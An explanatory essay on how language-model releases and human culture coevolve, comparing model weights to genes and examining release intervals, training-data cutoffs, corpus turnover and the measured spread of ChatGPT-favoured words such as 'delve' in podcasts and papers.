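# Model releases and cultural change: how different speeds shape the coevolution of AI and culture

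## What is coevolving, and why compare it with genes and culture?

Language models and human culture change each other. A language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text by training on an enormous amount of it. People use these programs to write, study and think through problems, and pick up words and habits from them. Some of what people write afterwards is used to train later models. Biologists call it coevolution when two evolving things each change the conditions under which the other evolves, and some researchers on AI and culture have borrowed the word.

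AI models and culture change at different speeds. Developers release new versions of a model months apart, while the version in use affects how people write and speak every day. Genes and culture differ in the same way, since genes change over many generations and culture can change within one. Biologists and anthropologists have studied genes and culture together for about fifty years, and some, but not all, of their ideas about how slow and fast systems depend on each other apply to AI.

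### Culture, genes and their coevolution

Researchers who study cultural evolution define culture as information that affects behaviour and that people acquire from others through imitation, teaching or other social transmission. Bread recipes, greetings and ways of building an argument are all culture. A trick that someone works out alone becomes culture when another person learns it from them.

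Cultural evolution is the change of this information over time. Like the evolution of species, it involves variation, transmission and selection. In the bread example, variation is the different ways bakers in a town make their loaves. Transmission happens when apprentices learn from bakers, not always accurately. Selection happens when customers prefer one loaf and more apprentices therefore learn to make it. Culture can also change by chance, as when a good recipe vanishes because the only baker who knew it died. Biologists call such random change drift, in both genes and culture.

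Gene–culture coevolution, which some authors call dual inheritance, is the process in which genetic and cultural inheritance each change the conditions under which the other evolves. The standard example is the ability to digest milk sugar as an adult. Most people, like most mammals, lose this ability as they grow up, but in some populations with a long history of keeping cattle, many adults keep it because they carry particular genetic variants. The usual explanation is that dairying, a cultural practice, came first and made the variants useful. Their spread then made dairying more beneficial, which may have encouraged more of it. *Not by selection alone*, by Kasser, Lala and colleagues, describes selection on this gene as among the strongest known in the human genome. Researchers are still revising the timing and mechanism as they gather more ancient DNA.

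Kasser and colleagues also note that authors use the term both loosely and strictly. In the loose sense, a cultural practice only has to alter which genes help their carriers. The strict sense requires genetic and cultural changes to each drive further change in the other. They want to widen the subject beyond selection to include drift and migration, because most human genetic variation seems to result more from those than from selection. Whether genes or culture usually lead is a separate dispute.

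### How a model gets its weights

A language model is a network of many simple processing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly those units affect one another. Training sets the weights, which normally stay fixed while the model is in use. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, divides model development into stages.

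Pretraining is the expensive stage. The developer feeds the network billions or trillions of examples, and a language model's task in each is to predict the next piece of text. After a wrong guess, the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the right answer more likely. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

Developers then prepare the model for use through post-training. They train it further on chosen examples and use reinforcement learning, which rewards some answers and penalizes others. The reward often depends on which answers people prefer.

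Releasing a model means making it available to others, either as weights that anyone can download (an open-weight model) or only through the developer's service. Deploying a model means using it in a product. For example, GPT-5 is a model, and ChatGPT is a product that combines several models with a chat window and web access. A model generation lasts from the release of one set of weights until another set replaces it as the main deployed model.

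A developer can change what an AI system does without changing the model's weights, by editing the standing instructions the model receives, connecting it to a search engine or giving it a store of memories about the user. These layers can change faster than the weights.

### Once round the loop

The loop starts with human text. *Once Upon a Time* (2025) estimates that a modern model is trained on around 10 trillion words, while a child hears 100 million to 1 billion words by the age of 13. A model therefore learns from at least ten thousand times as much language as a child hears by that age, and from far more people than anyone could meet.

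Next, the model's output reaches people. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly after its release in late 2022, both in about 740,000 hours of podcasts and in 360,000 academic talks. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews this work, including an analysis that estimated what would have happened without ChatGPT and attributed the rise to the model. The influence on writing is more direct, because people paste in the model's output. An analysis of more than 15 million abstracts in the medical database PubMed implies that people used a language model on at least 13.5% of the abstracts from 2024.

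The training data do not explain the overuse of "delve", and the evidence in the same review points to post-training on human preferences. This matters for the loop because a model that only returned the average of what it had read would add little to the language. Instead, speakers took up a habit from the model that was absent from the human record, or much weaker there.

In the last step people's later text, together with text that models wrote outright, trains the next model. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) analyses a simple version. With unlimited data, a newly trained model reproduces the mixture of text in its training set. Suppose that a share *a* of the mixture comes from a constant human source H and the rest from the previous model, P. Then

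P(next) = *a*H + (1 − *a*)P

and the model's distance from the human source shrinks by the factor 1 − *a* at every round. With a fifth of the data from people, about half of any odd habit has gone after three rounds. A fairly small amount of real data is thus enough to keep a chain of models from wandering off, which is a reassuring result.

It depends, however, on the human source not changing, and coevolution begins when that assumption fails. If people have taken to saying "delve", fresh human text contains the word too, so removing every machine-written page from the training set would not remove the habit. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) describes the outcome as a mixed linguistic population, in which models learn from people and people adapt their language to models.

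### Weights in the place of genes

Set beside gene–culture coevolution, the loop looks like this.

| | Genes and culture | Weights and AI-influenced culture |
|---|---|---|
| Slow side | Genes | Model weights |
| Fast side | Culture | Culture that people form partly under the influence of models |
| How the slow side changes | Mutation, selection, drift and migration | Training, with results that arrive at separate releases |
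| Slow side acts on fast side | Genes affect what people learn easily and what they like | The deployed model supplies words, ideas and advice |
| Fast side acts on slow side | Practices such as dairying change which genes help their carriers | People's text and preferences train later models |
| One generation | About 20 years in humans | Usually months |

The two pairs are alike in the respects the table covers. In both, each side forms part of the other's environment, and the slow side stays fixed while the fast side adjusts to it. *TerraLingua* (2026), a study of simulated societies of language models, draws the same parallel within those societies. Because the models' weights are frozen, their behaviour can grow more complex only through changes in their shared environment, such as the texts they leave for one another.

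Weights are less like genes in how they change. Mutations arise without regard to what an organism needs, whereas developers change weights on purpose, and training moves them in whatever direction improves the score. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment designed to make weights behave like a genome, in which a small model writes a program that copies the model's own weight file and alters about one weight in ten thousand at random. No developer of commercial models works this way. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures* (2026) keeps the biological language by treating researchers as the environment, where their design choices, their benchmarks and the judgement of their peers determine which kinds of network survive. That is closer to dog breeding than to wild evolution. Breeders also get traits they did not intend,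 just as OpenAI presumably did not intend to make people say "delve".

A developer can also withdraw a release, while no one can recall a gene variant from a population. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers cannot recall open-weight models after releasing them. Withdrawing a model also does not undo the habits that its users have already acquired and passed on.

A human population has one gene pool, but its culture interacts with many AI lineages, or model families, at once. Competing companies release these models on their own schedules, so one family may be changing while another is not. The families are not fully separate, because developers often train a smaller model on the output of a stronger one, a method called distillation, which can carry traits from one family to another. *Universal statistical signatures of evolution in artificial intelligence architectures*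 also reports that forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had strongly correlated errors (r = 0.77, where 1 would mean perfect correlation). For some purposes, several families may therefore influence culture much as a single family would.

The deepest difference between the two cases is how culture changes the slower side. Dairying affected genes indirectly, by changing who had more surviving children, and over many generations the useful variants became common. Developers train a new AI model directly on the cultural record, so a phrase that people coined last year can be in the weights at the next release. But most of that record is old, so recent culture makes up a small part of what the model learns from. Each model generation therefore inherits from the whole cultural record as well as from the previous model. A mathematical model of gene frequencies will misdescribe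 how culture affects AI, even where it describes the difference in speed quite well.

### Machines inside cultural evolution

One response to these failures is to stop looking for genes and treat the machines as part of culture. *Machine culture* (Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) built the framework that much later work uses. It defines machine culture as culture that machines mediate or generate, and argues that intelligent machines now affect variation, transmission and selection all at once.

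Their clearest case of variation comes from the board game Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol, partly with moves that no strong player would have considered. AlphaGo estimated that a human had a 1 in 10,000 chance of playing its move 37 in the second game. The quality of professional play had barely improved since 1950, but it rose sharply after the match. Players copied the program and also developed moves that differed from both earlier human play and the program's.

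The main example of transmission is the chatbot, which holds a large part of the written record and passes it on in conversation, as a teacher might. Selection runs in both directions. Recommender systems on shopping sites and social networks select what people see and whom they learn from. People select machines when they choose one product over another, curate training data, or rate answers during post-training. Brinkmann and colleagues also thought it inevitable that future machines would train on a mixture of human and machine content.

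Much of the framework was openly conjectural in 2023, but experiments have since tested parts of it. In *Propagation and preservation of AI-discovered problem-solving strategies in human culture* (2025), people could learn from earlier players of a game, and some players in the first generation were machines that had found a counterintuitive strategy. People preferred to learn from the machines and wrote the strategy down for others. By the last generation, every human player had learned from a machine, directly or through other players. The study suggests that this may happen only within a fairly narrow range of conditions, because the result depends on how hard a strategy is to discover and to pass on.

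Later papers describe the models' double position in different ways. *The dynamics of cultural systems* (2026) calls them both products of cultural evolution and new agents in it. In *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture*, Guilbeault, Srinivasa Desikan and Evans (2026) describe them as a mirror and an engine. They conclude that the better a model captures a culture, the more people build on the model and the more the culture then changes because of it, which is a problem for forecasting.

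The machine-culture framework describes the return path better than the genetic comparison does, but it is less useful on timing. Brinkmann and colleagues list the long-term dynamics of human–machine coevolution among their open questions. For those dynamics, the comparison with slow-changing genes and faster-changing culture is still more useful.

### Does culture really outpace biology?

That guide rests on the belief that culture changes faster than biology, which for a long time nobody had tested systematically. There are good reasons to believe it. People can improve a technique before they pass it on, and they learn from teachers and friends as well as from parents, so a cultural change need not wait for the next generation. But some cases fit the belief poorly. Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years, while finches on the Galápagos Islands change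 in body form from year to year.

Perreault (2012), in *The Pace of Cultural Evolution*, collected 573 rates of change in human technologies from the archaeological literature, among them the lengths of stone points, the thickness of pots and the size of longhouses. On the other side stood 503 rates of change in the bodies of animals, living and fossil. The common unit was the darwin. One darwin is a change by a factor of *e*, about 2.718, in a million years. If a trait measures *x*₁ at first and *x*₂ later, and Δ*t* is the time between in millions of years, then

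rate in darwins = |ln *x*₂ − ln *x*₁| / Δ*t*

Rates in darwins use a logarithm, so they depend only on proportional change. A stone point and a longhouse that each grow by 2% in a year both change at about 20,000 darwins.

The simple average rate of change was higher for culture (4,709 darwins) than for biology (3,187), but the two sets of rates overlapped enormously. The averages also mixed changes measured over months with changes measured over millions of years, and in both sets the rates were lower when the interval was longer. So Perreault fitted a line to each set and compared the two at equal intervals.

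| Interval | Technologies | Animal bodies |
|---|---|---|
| About one month | 76,104 darwins (1% change) | 76,104 darwins (1% change) |
| One year | 21,989 darwins (2.2%) | 14,707 darwins (1.5%) |
| 1,000 years | 348.5 darwins (42%) | 60.9 darwins (6%) |

The lines meet at 0.126 years, or 46 days, which Perreault rounds to a month. Over a year, culture changes about 50% faster than bodies do, and over a millennium it changes nearly six times as fast. This is mostly because cultural changes keep adding up over periods in which bodily changes largely cancel out or stop.

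Measured rates of change fall over longer intervals partly because change reverses. If pots grow thicker for a century and thinner for the next, each century shows change but the two together show almost none. A trait that wanders at random moves away from its starting point only in proportion to the square root of the time, so its measured rate drops as the interval grows. Traits also run into limits, since an arrowhead can only get so long before it stops working, but the time we divide by can keep growing. *Causes and Consequences of Apparent Timescaling Across All Estimated Evolutionary Rates* (Harmon, Pennell and colleagues, 2021) describes the same decline in rates of DNA change and in rates at which new species form.

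Measurement error adds to the effect, perhaps a great deal. If an archaeologist misjudges a length by 1%, that error alone produces an apparent rate of about 10,000 darwins over one year and about 10 over 1,000 years. In *Noise leads to the perceived increase in evolutionary rates*, O'Meara and Beaulieu (2024) shuffled the amounts of change among the time intervals in a set of 5,886 biological rates, which destroyed any real link between the two. A curve fitted to the shuffled data explained on average 85.6% of the variation in the real rates, compared with 86.9% for a curve fitted to the real data.

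This affects the reading of Perreault's figures in two ways. First, speeds have to be compared over equal intervals, because with unequal ones either culture or biology can appear faster. Biology appears 42 times faster when it is measured over a year and culture over a millennium, while culture appears 361 times faster when the intervals are swapped. Second, equal intervals do not remove the noise, which may differ between pots and bones and has the most effect when the interval is short. The wide gap at 1,000 years is therefore more reliable than the near-tie at a month.

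Modern culture also provides contrary evidence. Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution* reports a study by the biologist Armand Leroi and colleagues, who tracked 17,094 hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 novels and 170,577 medical articles over decades. These changed about as fast as Darwin's finches, two moths and a snail. The animals were a demanding comparison, because biologists had chosen to study them in the hope of seeing evolution happen. Leroi's team accepts that some technologies may evolve faster than organisms. Perreault measured only technologies and left open whether norms, institutions or language behave the same way, so his archaeological ratios cannot be assumed to apply to language, where the influence of AI is easiest to see.

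The rule about intervals applies to model weights, and it matters more for them than for genes. A model's weights normally stay fixed between releases, and on release day users get a whole new set. Measured over a week, the supposedly slow side's rate of change is either zero or very large, depending on whether the week includes a release. Comparing a model's typical rate of change with that of the surrounding culture requires intervals that span several releases.

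## How long is a model generation, and how late does culture reach the weights?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish their models' release and retirement dates. They usually also publish a knowledge cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end. We can use these dates to measure two delays. The release interval, *T*, is the time between one set of deployed weights and the next. The data lag, *L*, is the time between a cultural change being recorded as data and the release of weights trained on that data. If a company released a new model every month but always trained it on text that ends in 2023, *T* would stay at one month while *L* grew with each release.

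### A new word's way into the weights

A language model learns a new word mainly from text, so someone has to write the word down first, and spoken slang may go unwritten for a long time. A developer then has to collect that text. Anthropic (2026) describes its training data as a mixture of public web text, public and private datasets, text that other models generated, and some data from users. The company removes duplicates and filters what remains. Removing duplicates probably holds back fashions in particular, because a catchphrase spreads largely as copies of the same few sentences.

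Text from before the cutoff can go into pretraining, while later text is left for a later model. Post-training can then keep a new word out of the model's answers. The model may predict the word well in other people's sentences but learn, from raters who dislike it, not to use it in its own. The model usually goes through further safety testing before users get the new weights.

According to the LifeArchitect site's reference page *GPT-4*, the model's training data ended in September 2021, and training ran from May to August 2022. OpenAI says it then spent eight months on safety research and testing before releasing GPT-4 in March 2023. The newest text in the training data was therefore about 17 months old at release, and training accounted for only about three of those months.

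By 2026 the same steps could take much less time. Anthropic gives Claude Opus 5 a cutoff of May 2026 and released the model on 24 July, less than three months later. A pretraining run of several months could not have started after the cutoff and finished before the release, so either the run was short or Anthropic added the newest text to training that had already begun.

Post-training can take weeks. OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 for programming, 34 days after GPT-5.2. Developers can also change a model shortly before release. When early testers of GPT-6.2 complained that it got stuck in loops and stopped tasks too soon, OpenAI replied that some of them had missed last-minute improvements (Keverenge, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

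### Release dates and cutoffs

The table below gives dates for some of Anthropic's and OpenAI's main models. Anthropic sells several levels of model, called Haiku, Sonnet, Opus and Fable, from cheapest to most expensive. OpenAI calls its most capable GPT-6 models Astra. The last column shows when each model leaves the API, the service that lets other companies' software use it.

Most release and retirement dates come from OpenAI's *Changelog* and deprecation list and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*. Anthropic's earliest possible retirement dates fall exactly a year after release, so they also give the release dates. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* page confirms the one-year gap for that model. The date for Claude Opus 3 comes from the model's full name. The Claude cutoffs are from Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* and *Models overview*, and the GPT-6 Astra cutoff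 is from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The other GPT cutoffs come from outside listings: LifeArchitect's for GPT-4, *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* (2026) for GPT-4o, Koog's *GPT5* for GPT-5, Sulat for GPT-5.5 and TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra* for GPT-6.2.

| Model | Release | Data cutoff | Gap (months) | Leaves the API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14 Mar 2023 | Sep 2021 | 17 | — |
| GPT-4o | 13 May 2024 | 1 Oct 2023 | 7 | 14 Jan 2027 |
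| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 30 Sep 2024 | 10 | 11 Dec 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 24 Apr 2026 | 1 Dec 2025 | 5 | No date announced |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 Sep 2026 | 30 Apr 2026 | 4 | No date announced |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 17 Nov 2026 | 18 May 2026 | 6 | No date announced |
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | Aug 2023 | 6 | 5 Jan 2026 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | Jul 2025 | 2 | 30 Nov 2026 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 Feb 2026 | Aug 2025 | 5 | Not before 5 Feb 2027 |
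| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 Apr 2026 | Jan 2026 | 2 | Not before 16 Apr 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 Jun 2026 | Jan 2026 | 4 | Not before 9 Jun 2027 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 Jul 2026 | May 2026 | 2 | Not before 24 Jul 2027 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 9 Nov 2026 | Jun 2026 | 4 | Not before 9 Nov 2027 |

The gap between training cutoff and release has shrunk from 17 months for GPT-4 to between two and six months for 2026 models, but not steadily. GPT-6.2 Astra came out 75 days after GPT-6 Astra with a cutoff only 18 days later, so its newest training text was older at release than GPT-6 Astra's had been.

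The gap is also only the shortest possible *L*, since it applies to text from the last days before the cutoff. A word that enters the record just after a cutoff can only enter the weights of a model with a later cutoff. In Anthropic's 2026 releases, for example, a word that people were writing by the end of January could be in Opus 4.7 by mid-April, two and a half months later. A word that appeared on 1 February was too late for Opus 4.7, and also for Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, which all came out by the end of June with the same January cutoff. Anthropic's first model that could have learned it was Opus 5, released nearly six months after the word appeared. Users had received new weights four times in eleven weeks, all trained on text that ended in January.

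A model may learn little about the last months before its cutoff because too little had been written about them. *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* notes that Anthropic distinguishes the training cutoff from an earlier "reliable" cutoff, up to which the model's knowledge is solid. For Sonnet 4.5, the training cutoff was July 2025 and the reliable cutoff was January 2025, so the lag at release was two months by the first date and eight by the second. The gap presumably exists partly because people keep writing about any given month for years afterwards. Sources also differ on which date they quote. For Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's help page gives August 2025 as the end of the training data, while *LLM Knowledge Cutoff Dates* lists August 2025 as the reliable cutoff and January 2026 as the end.

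### How short is *T*?

OpenAI released eight flagship models from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6.2 in November 2026. The intervals ranged from 28 to 98 days and averaged 67. Anthropic's Opus releases from 4.6 to 5.5, all in 2026, were 57 days apart on average. Earlier, GPT-4o had been out for almost 15 months when GPT-5 replaced it as ChatGPT's default, and the gap between Opus 3 and Opus 4 was similar.

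Part of this apparent speeding-up comes from how OpenAI names its models. It updated GPT-4o in August 2024, November 2024 and January 2025 without renaming it. If each update counts as a new set of weights, *T* was already about three months. For 2026, OpenAI's changelog records eight changes to the everyday chat model behind ChatGPT between 10 February and 7 October, or about one every five weeks, which is a shorter interval than the one between flagship releases. So *T* has probably fallen from about three months to one or two, rather than from fifteen months to two.

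A model generation is therefore now a month or two long, but its boundaries are blurred. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, treat releases of GPT, Gemini and Claude as cultural generations in a simulation, and they warn that clean boundaries are an idealisation because releases and users' decisions to switch do not coincide. Under OpenAI's retirement dates, software can use GPT-5 for 16 months after its release, though OpenAI had a newer flagship after 98 days. A company that built its product on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o and keeps it until it is retired will have used one set of weights for almost two and a half years. If the company then moves to GPT-6 Luna, as OpenAI recommends, its users will skip every generation in between.

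Developers eventually force the change by withdrawing old models. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives the cost and complexity of keeping old models available as the reason. According to Anthropic's *Adapting to new model personas after deprecations*, the company has usually begun to withdraw a model about a year after release, so several generations are in use at once.

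### New weights from an old base

A developer can release new weights without new pretraining by post-training an existing base model again. This changes the model's behavior and skills but leaves most of what it learned from text in place. Such a release picks up much less recent culture than a newly pretrained model would, because new phrases and changed attitudes come in mostly through new pretraining text.

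Outsiders can't easily tell which kind of release they are looking at, and the version number doesn't help. In January 2025 OpenAI moved GPT-4o's cutoff from November 2023 to June 2024 without changing the name. Zenken's *ChatGPT's Knowledge Cutoff Has Moved to June 2024* (2025) quotes the release notes, in which OpenAI described the updated model as improved especially on "cultural and social trends". A new model can also have old data. In March 2025 OpenAI released a model for operating computers whose data ended in October 2023, 17 months earlier. BGR's *GPT-4o Is The Best ChatGPT Model, But It Has One Weakness* criticized GPT-4o for launching with an older cutoff than the GPT-4 version before it.

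The cutoff is a better clue. Models with the same cutoff, such as Opus 4.7, Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5, may share a base or at least a corpus, the body of text used for training. A shared cutoff doesn't prove a shared base, because a company can pretrain two models of different sizes on the same text. A later cutoff shows that a model was trained on newer text, but the developer may have added that text to an existing base instead of starting again. According to the stated dates, the cutoffs of Anthropic's main models moved three times from August 2025 to June 2026, while the company released new weights far more often. Most of the recent fall in *T* may therefore come from repeated post-training, but outsiders cannot confirm this.

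### Shorter routes from culture to weights

A new word can take months to reach a model through pretraining, but opinions about how a model should talk can reach it much sooner, through the preferences that post-training rewards. If people have recently grown tired of flattery, ratings collected this month can make the next release less flattering, even though the pretraining corpus contains decades of flattering letters.

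Anthropic's training mixture can also include users' feedback and bug reports, along with data that users have explicitly permitted the company to train on. This data reflects what people currently want from a model, but only those who use it and agree to share.

Developers also introduce norms deliberately. Anthropic post-trains Claude towards values it has written down in a constitution. A norm that enters this way need not be common in the corpus, since a handful of people can decide on it and write it down. Developers also respond to complaints. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and Opus 5 on 24 July, 45 days later. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes Opus 5 as an answer to some of the complaints about Fable, although part of the answer was a lower price. GPT-5.1 is probably a clearer example of a developer changing a model's manner.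 It followed GPT-5 by 98 days, and OpenAI promised warmer and more natural answers, according to 9to5Mac. Developers' suppression of "delve" is another example of their direct influence.

These routes are quick because they transmit few cultural changes. Raters can raise or lower how often a model uses a word it already has, but they are a poor way to teach it a whole generation's slang. Developers can correct a habit only after someone notices it. Fresh pretraining text, by contrast, brings in thousands of small changes that nobody has listed, including ones no rater would think to reward.

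### Why a large corpus responds slowly

The training cutoff is the date of the newest text in a corpus, and most of a large corpus is much older. If culture changes completely on some point, and a tenth of the text was written after the change, the average of the corpus moves only a tenth of the way to the new view.

Suppose all text written before a certain date uses an old spelling and all text written after it uses a new one. Before each training run, the developer updates the corpus in one of three ways: replacing all of it, replacing a random tenth, or keeping all the old text and adding a fixed amount of new text. If a tenth is replaced each time, the new spelling's share after *n* rounds is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. If nothing is removed and the first addition makes up a tenth of the resulting corpus, the share is *n*/(*n* + 9).

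| Rounds | Everything replaced | A tenth replaced | Old text kept, new text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 100% | 19% | 18% |
| 5 | 100% | 41% | 36% |
| 10 | 100% | 65% | 53% |
| 20 | 100% | 88% | 69% |

The accumulating corpus changes most slowly because each addition is a smaller share of the total. If each round took a little over three months, the average gap between Anthropic's cutoffs, ten rounds would take nearly three years, and almost half the relevant text would still have the old spelling. The figure of one tenth is only an example, since neither company publishes how much of each corpus is new.

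Real models probably respond faster than this average. Developers can give recent text extra weight in training. A model also predicts text from its context, so a user who writes in the new spelling will tend to get it back, even if the old one is more common in the corpus. The calculation also applies only to new forms that have to displace old ones. A name for something new has no older form to displace, so a model can learn it from a very small part of the corpus.

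In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) replaced all the training text at each generation, though only with text written by models. They took two small open-weight models through ten generations, training each generation on 50,000 passages written by the previous one. Every generation started from the same original weights, so changes could pass between generations only through the text. Among other things, they measured how reliably sentences with similar meanings had similar structures. This measure rose to 0.47 by the third generation, then fell to 0.31 by the tenth.

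The text alone therefore produced a large change in a few rounds, with nothing passed on in the weights. Selection mattered as well as quantity. Keeping the 70% of passages that scored best on tests of usefulness sustained the measure, while keeping a random 70% did not. The experiment is an extreme case because no new human text was added to correct the models, and each round involved brief extra training instead of a full pretraining run.

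### What can change between releases

The fast layers of a system can change without a new model release. They are the system prompt (its standing instructions), web search and stored memories. A developer can edit the system prompt in an afternoon.

Anthropic's tests of Sonnet 5.5 show how much a system prompt can change a model's behavior. The company gave the model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 political topics, each pair asking for the same thing from opposite sides, and measured how often it acknowledged other points of view. It did so 41.4% of the time with no added instructions and 60.2% of the time on Anthropic's own site, where the system prompt includes an instruction to engage even-handedly across viewpoints. For the older Sonnet 5, the figures were 45.7% and 52.9%. The prompt thus raised Sonnet 5.5's rate by 18.8 percentage points, while the two models differed by only 4.3 points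 without a prompt. Sonnet 5's rate rose by only 7.2 points with its prompt, so how far a fast-changing layer like the system prompt can move a system depends partly on the weights, unless Anthropic had also improved the prompt between the two tests.

Web search is the most direct way to deal with old training data, and OpenAI recommends it to developers for covering events after a model's cutoff. A model that looks up last week's slang can explain it correctly. But the system searches only when something prompts it to, and the page it finds affects only that conversation. Nothing prompts a search to check whether a phrase the model uses all the time has come to sound dated or rude. Even the current date has to come from outside the weights, and in October 2026 OpenAI added an experimental setting that gives a model the current time as it works.

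Memories are narrower still, because they adapt the system to one person. A million users may take up the same new habit and each teach it to their own assistant without changing the assistant a new user gets. Developers can also change which model answers. GPT-5 launched with a router that automatically chose between a quick response and longer reasoning, and a company can adjust such a router without training anything.

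Fast layers therefore shorten the delay for facts and explicit rules. They do much less for a model's unprompted behaviour, such as the words and examples it tends to use, which still comes mainly from the weights. This is also the behaviour that people are likely to pick up without noticing.

### Is the slow side still slow?

A human generation is more than a hundred times as long as the two months between recent flagship models. It is often reasonable to assume that culture has time to settle before genes change at all. Whether the same assumption holds for AI models depends on the cultural change. A joke that comes and goes in three weeks fits within one model generation, but if a word takes a year to spread, a single company will release about six new flagships in that time.

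Even when *T* is short, models still take in most of the culture around them slowly. Weights can now change every month or two while the corpus behind them shifts by only a few per cent. When that happens, most of the change in the model comes from the developers' post-training and the ratings they collect.

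## How quickly does a model change the culture around it?

When people take up a model's habits, the culture around the model moves towards a new resting point. The cultural response time, τ, is the time culture takes to cover about 63% of that distance. The figure comes from the simplest curve of gradual change, in which culture closes a constant share of the remaining gap every month. If the full change would be *A*, the change after a time *t* is

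change = *A*(1 − e^(−*t*/τ))

The change reaches 63% of *A* when *t* equals τ, 86% after 2τ and 95% after 3τ. Measuring τ requires a known starting date, a record of the culture before and after that date, and enough time for the culture to settle. The last is the hardest to get because developers keep changing the models.

### Why words are the best clock

Word choice is the best-measured change. Recordings and documents have dates, so researchers can count how often a word appears each month. They can measure a model's habits the same way, by asking it to polish text that people wrote and counting the words it adds. Beliefs and manners are harder to track because surveys are infrequent and it is less clear what to count in the model.

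*Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) measured both the models' word use and people's speech, and its 2026 version follows speech up to April of that year. The researchers had OpenAI's models polish abstracts from arXiv, an online archive of research papers. Polishing by GPT-3.5-turbo multiplied the odds that an abstract contained "delve" by about 380. Polishing by GPT-5 multiplied them by 0.7, so that model uses the word a little less than people do.

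Words also become more or less common for reasons unrelated to a model's style. In the same recordings, "pandemic" and "vaccine" became rarer after 2022, while "gpu" and "python" became more common as interest in machine learning grew. "Delve" and "meticulous" aren't tied to the news or to AI as a subject, so if they become more common just after the release of a chatbot that overuses them, the chatbot may well be the cause.

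Speech is better evidence than writing because people can't paste a model's words into an unscripted conversation. The increase in "delve" was much larger in writing. According to Language Log's *Are LLMs writing PubMed articles?*, the share of PubMed entries containing the word rose from 35 per 100,000 in 2022 to 591 per 100,000 in the first part of 2024, a factor of nearly 17. In speech, the word became less than one and a half times as common as it would otherwise have been, even where the effect was strongest.

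### Eighteen months of "delve"

Yakura and colleagues began with 1.4 million English-language podcast episodes. They dropped monologues, then removed scripted shows with a classifier trained on human ratings of hesitations, repetitions and filler words. That left 824,634 episodes, or 737,083 hours of mostly unscripted talk, from 2017 to April 2026.

"Delve" might have become more common even without ChatGPT, so the researchers had to estimate how often it would have been used otherwise. They used a synthetic control, an artificial comparison series made from things the event is unlikely to have affected. They picked 100 words whose use had followed a similar path to that of "delve" over the six years before ChatGPT's release. They left out close synonyms, which people might swap for "delve", and words that ChatGPT itself uses unusually often or seldom. A program then found the weighted average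 of the 100 that best matched the earlier history of "delve". That average was about 24% "arc", 20% "dose", 16% "convey", 12% "trauma" and 11% "Mars", with small shares of a few others. The words' meanings don't affect the match, which depends only on how their use changed over time. After November 2022, the average serves as the estimate of how "delve" would have been used without ChatGPT, and the gap between it and the word's actual use is the estimated effect.

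The table gives that gap for two periods, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Podcasts | 13–18 months after release | November 2025 – April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% (+22 to +63) | −15% (−35 to +8) |
| Education | +32% (−5 to +75) | −11% (−40 to +31) |
| Business | +31% (0 to +67) | −30% (−50 to +3) |
| Sample across all categories | +9% (−15 to +32) | −35% (−57 to −7) |
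| Sports | −7% (−40 to +41) | −38% (−68 to +13) |

The evidence that "delve" became more common in science and technology podcasts is strong. When the researchers repeated the analysis for each of the 100 comparison words, as if ChatGPT had favoured it, none rose as much as "delve". Removing the ten shows that used "delve" most made almost no difference. The evidence is weaker elsewhere. Use of the word probably rose in education and business podcasts too, but the intervals for both reach zero, and there is no clear effect in sports or in the sample across all categories. People who make technology podcasts presumably encountered ChatGPT's prose earlier and more often than people who make sports podcasts.

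The method assumes that ChatGPT did not affect the use of the comparison words, which the researchers admit they cannot guarantee. A mix fitted to the years up to 2022 is also a reasonable guide to early 2024 but a less reliable one to 2026, so I would put more weight on the first column of figures than on the second.

"Delve" was an extreme case. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favours most, 28 grew faster in use after its release, 13 of them clearly. On average their use grew about 7% a year faster than before, compared with their controls. The use of "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" has stayed elevated. Words that ChatGPT avoids did not become rarer in speech, so people seem to pick up the words a model favours without dropping the ones it avoids.

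Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, separately analysed 22.1 million words from 17 conversational podcasts, comparing mostly 2019–2021 with 2023–2025. Use of AI-associated words rose by about 23% overall, while use of their synonyms barely changed. "Delve" rose by 47%, close to the figure from the larger study, but it appeared only a few dozen times in each period, so the rise could be chance. "Significant" is far more common, and its 17% rise is unlikely to be chance. "Crucial" and "realm", which were also on the list of AI-associated words, became clearly rarer.

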